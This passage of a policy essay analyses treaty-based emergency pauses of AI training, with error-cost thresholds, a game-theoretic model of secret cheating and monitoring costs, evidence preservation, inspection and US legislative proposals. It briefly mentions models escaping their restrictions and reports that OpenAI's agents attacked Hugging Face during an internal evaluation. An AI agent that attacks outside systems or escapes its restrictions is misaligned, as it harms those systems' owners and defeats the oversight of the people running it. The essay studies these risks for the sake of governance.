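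The formula also assumes that the pause works. A month's halt may only postpone a disaster by a month, unless somebody uses the time to find and fix the problem. Suppose a pause has one chance in ten of averting a real danger. With C at 1 and H at 99, the combined chance that the danger is real and that the pause averts it must exceed 1 per cent to justify the pause, so the danger must be more than 10 per cent likely.

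These corrections raise the threshold, but an applicant can often lower it again by claiming a larger H. A treaty therefore needs a minimum standard of evidence that applies however large the alleged harm is, and plausibility could be that standard. It would have to mean factual plausibility, because the legal right would rarely be in doubt under a treaty that prohibits dangerous training. The applicant should have to identify a training run, describe how it could lead to severe harm, and support that description with evidence such as a test result or a whistleblower's documents, not only its own fears.

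The US Supreme Court set a much higher minimum in 2008. Lower courts had restricted the Navy's use of sonar in training exercises off California, partly because of a possibility of irreparable harm to whales and other marine mammals. The Supreme Court lifted the disputed restrictions and held that applicants must show that such harm is *likely*. That standard would be too strict for an emergency pause, since by the time anyone can show that a catastrophe is likely, it may be too late to prevent it.

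### Objections to a low threshold

False alarms may accumulate. If states file 20 independent requests, each with a 5 per cent chance of leading to a mistaken pause, the chance of at least one such pause is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A treaty with a low threshold will therefore probably halt some harmless training eventually.

This is less damaging than it sounds, because the expected number of mistaken pauses is only one. If a mistaken pause does 1 unit of harm and the disaster does 99, the 20 requests together would need only a little more than a 1 per cent chance of preventing a disaster to be justified. A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes the mistakes are independent, when a single unreliable test could set off pauses at several companies at once. After a few false alarms, governments might also stop obeying, and states already ignore the substance of about half of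 the ICJ's orders.

Rivals may also file requests just to slow each other down. American federal courts discourage abuse of preliminary injunctions by normally requiring the applicant to post security, which can compensate the other side if the order proves wrong. An AI treaty could do the same, or it could make the applicant pause its own comparable training while the tribunal considers the request. But a state with no AI industry would have nothing to pause, and security large enough to deter a superpower would shut out a small state with real evidence. It would probably work better to let any state submit evidence but have the technical body decide whether to request a pause. Even that body could be manipulated. Finke points out that someone who wanted to keep limits in force could deliberately cause AI incidents.

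An interim pause may also become permanent. Officials who lift it will take the blame for any disaster that follows, while few people will blame officials who keep it for delaying benefits. The error-cost rule can make this worse. Suppose the danger is initially 10 per cent likely, and inspectors use a method that never raises a false alarm and detects a real danger four times out of five. If they find nothing, the probability falls to about 2 per cent. The pause then ends if the threshold is 10 per cent, but continues if it is 1 per cent.

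### A pause that weakens with time

Long pauses have a further problem, which Gan (2026) describes in *Agreements Have a Clock* using a model of two rival countries. Both have agreed to stop improving their AI, but the computing power available to them keeps doubling every six months. One country is six months behind the other. If it secretly resumed work on the first day of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. That is longer than its original lag because much of its progress comes from copying the leader's advances, and it has less left to copy as the gap closes.

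Started a year into the pause, the same secret programme would need only 8.61 months to catch up, and started after two years it would need 5.74, because it would begin with more computing power. The visible gap between the two countries would be the same, but the leader would have less time to discover the cheating and respond.

Gan then works out how long both countries would be willing to pay for inspections. In the example, a country's payoff is 1 if both race, 2.5 if both pause and 3.2 if it cheats successfully. Compared with racing, successful cheating gains a country 2.2 and pausing together gains it 1.5. To deter cheating, inspectors must detect it at a monthly rate of at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, divided by the number of months available for a response. Monitoring costs each country 27 times the detection rate. Neither will spend more than its gain of 1.5, so the highest rate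 they will pay for is 1.5/27, or about 0.056 a month.

The required rate reaches that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the response time has fallen to 6.89 months. After that, deterring the follower costs more than either country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring moves this date to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If both countries commit to the same verified safety research, cooperation lasts until month 25.5. A two-month delay between discovering the cheating and restarting work brings the date forward to month 10.9.

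Gan chose the inputs behind these figures for illustration. The model also assumes that every finding of cheating is true, so it leaves out the false alarms that a low threshold would produce. At the minimum rate of monitoring, inspectors would catch a secret programme in time in only about 32 per cent of cases. That may be enough to deter a government from cheating, but it would be poor protection against one that cheated anyway.

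The general point seems right, however, and it counts against long pauses much more than short ones. After a six-month joint pause, the follower would still need 10.25 months to catch up. The model even somewhat supports a brief pause by one country alone, because a leader that stops stays ahead for up to a year while its rival continues. That margin depends on a clear lead at the start, so two countries of equal ability would not have it.

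### Safeguards from court practice

Unlike the ICJ's open-ended measures, an emergency pause should lapse automatically, perhaps after 30 days, unless the tribunal votes to renew it. American courts already limit their most urgent orders in a similar way. A temporary restraining order issued without notice to the other side expires within 14 days, unless the judge extends it for a similar period for good cause or the other side agrees to a longer extension.

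A fixed end date gives the developer a reason to stall, so time during which it withholds records should not count towards the pause. Finke notes that time limits also let developers spend the restriction preparing to speed up once it ends. A month leaves less time for this than the five years Finke has in mind, but the tribunal could still forbid a paused developer to add chips to the halted run.

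The first order in any case should be to preserve the evidence. Myanmar failed to do so during its case, and an AI developer could delete logs, training code or intermediate copies of a model much more easily than an army can remove a mass grave. Keeping these records is a small burden for an innocent developer, so the tribunal could order it on very weak evidence, and it could presume that any records that disappear would have counted against the developer.

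Independent experts would then have to examine the model before the pause ran out. Whether the pause continues should depend on their report, unlike in the land reclamation case, where the experts reported after ITLOS had ruled. It is less clear what experts could establish about a model in a month. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that most verification methods still needed years of research and that the science of evaluating models was too young to establish many important properties. Scholefield and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute likewise said in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe.

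The treaty therefore shouldn't make renewal depend on a general finding that a model is safe or unsafe. Experts could more realistically establish whether the model escaped its restrictions and whether the developer has fixed the cause. They would also need to confirm that the model they tested was the one in training, not a harmless substitute. Scher and Thiergart thought that physical access to data centres could often make up for missing technology, which is a good reason to send inspectors on the first day.

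*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research. Several would help a tribunal gather evidence, including protected channels for whistleblowers, with rewards and asylum, and search warrants approved by an international judge whose appointment the host country has consented to. Scher also warns that no state has ever used its right under the Chemical Weapons Convention to demand a short-notice inspection of a site in another member state. Accusing another government of cheating is a serious diplomatic step, so inspections under an AI treaty should start automatically when a pause begins.

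Some activity would escape the inspectors anyway. About half of the new techniques behind two well-known AI models needed fewer than eight high-end chips to develop, according to an analysis that Scher cites, and no known method can find every cluster of that size. A tribunal could confirm that a large training run had stopped, but not that all the research behind it had.

The tribunal should also try narrower measures first, as the ITLOS chamber did when it stopped Ghana's new drilling but let work on existing wells continue. The error-cost rule supports this. If C is 1 and H is 9, a pause is justified only if the danger is at least 10 per cent likely. If disconnecting the model from the internet would protect people equally well with a C of only 0.1, the threshold for that measure would be 0.1/9.1, or about 1 per cent, so the tribunal could order it earlier and on weaker evidence.

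The same reasoning supports a higher standard for each renewal, because longer pauses cause greater losses. If a one-month pause causes a loss of 1 and H is 99, the threshold is 1 per cent. A two-year pause would cause a loss of at least 24, which raises the threshold to at least 24/123, or almost 20 per cent. The tribunal has to count the whole length of the pause, because otherwise it could approve 24 one-month pauses in a row, each at the 1 per cent threshold.

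A treaty could combine these safeguards in stages. The periods below are only examples.

| Stage | What the tribunal can order | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Preserve records and admit inspectors | A specific concern about an identified model |
| Up to 30 days | Narrower limits, or a pause if those would not be enough | Plausible danger, with some evidence beyond the request itself |
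| Up to 90 more days | The same | A prima facie case, after an expert report and a hearing |
| Longer | The same, for a fixed term | A finding, on full evidence, that the danger is serious and the developer has not fixed it |

Under this design, some dangerous training may resume because the experts could not prove the danger in time. The negotiators could reduce that risk by requiring the developer to prove safety at the last stage, but a developer that could not do so would face a permanent ban.

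### Prior approval or proof in court

The US Congress faces the same choice about the burden of proof in national legislation. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Anthropic had circulated a different bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that this bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Neither proposal was law in early December 2026.

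When the evidence is unclear, prior approval keeps a model off the market, while the rule in Anthropic's bill lets its developer release it. The case for prior approval is that the developer holds most of the evidence and that no judge can recall a model once people have copied it. Scholefield and colleagues describe a similar argument by Miotti and Akash Wasil, who want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". The main difficulty is that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, so a cautious regulator could refuse almost everything, and a refusal, unlike an emergency pause, need not have an end date.

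A court standard protects companies better against mistaken or politically motivated refusals. The government has to present its evidence to an independent judge, and models with no evidence against them reach the public without delay. The standard also encourages better evidence. The researcher Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, assumes that governments will have to prove danger and wants tests that would convince policymakers and the public, such as a controlled trial of whether AI enables non-experts to make a biological weapon.

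The Next Web reported that safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Much would depend on how judges read "imminent catastrophic risk". If a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe counts as a risk, the standard may not be far above what the error-cost rule recommends. Imminence is harder to show, for the same reasons as at the ICJ. The government would also need evidence from inside the company before it could file its case.

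A short pause triggered by plausible danger would help with that last problem. The government could delay a model's release for 30 days while it inspected the model and preserved the records, and then either prove its case in court or let the release go ahead. Developers would still have the protection of a judge, and officials would have time to find out whether they had a case. But a pause that applied only at release would come too late for some dangers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so a pause meant to prevent such incidents would have to cover training and testing as well.
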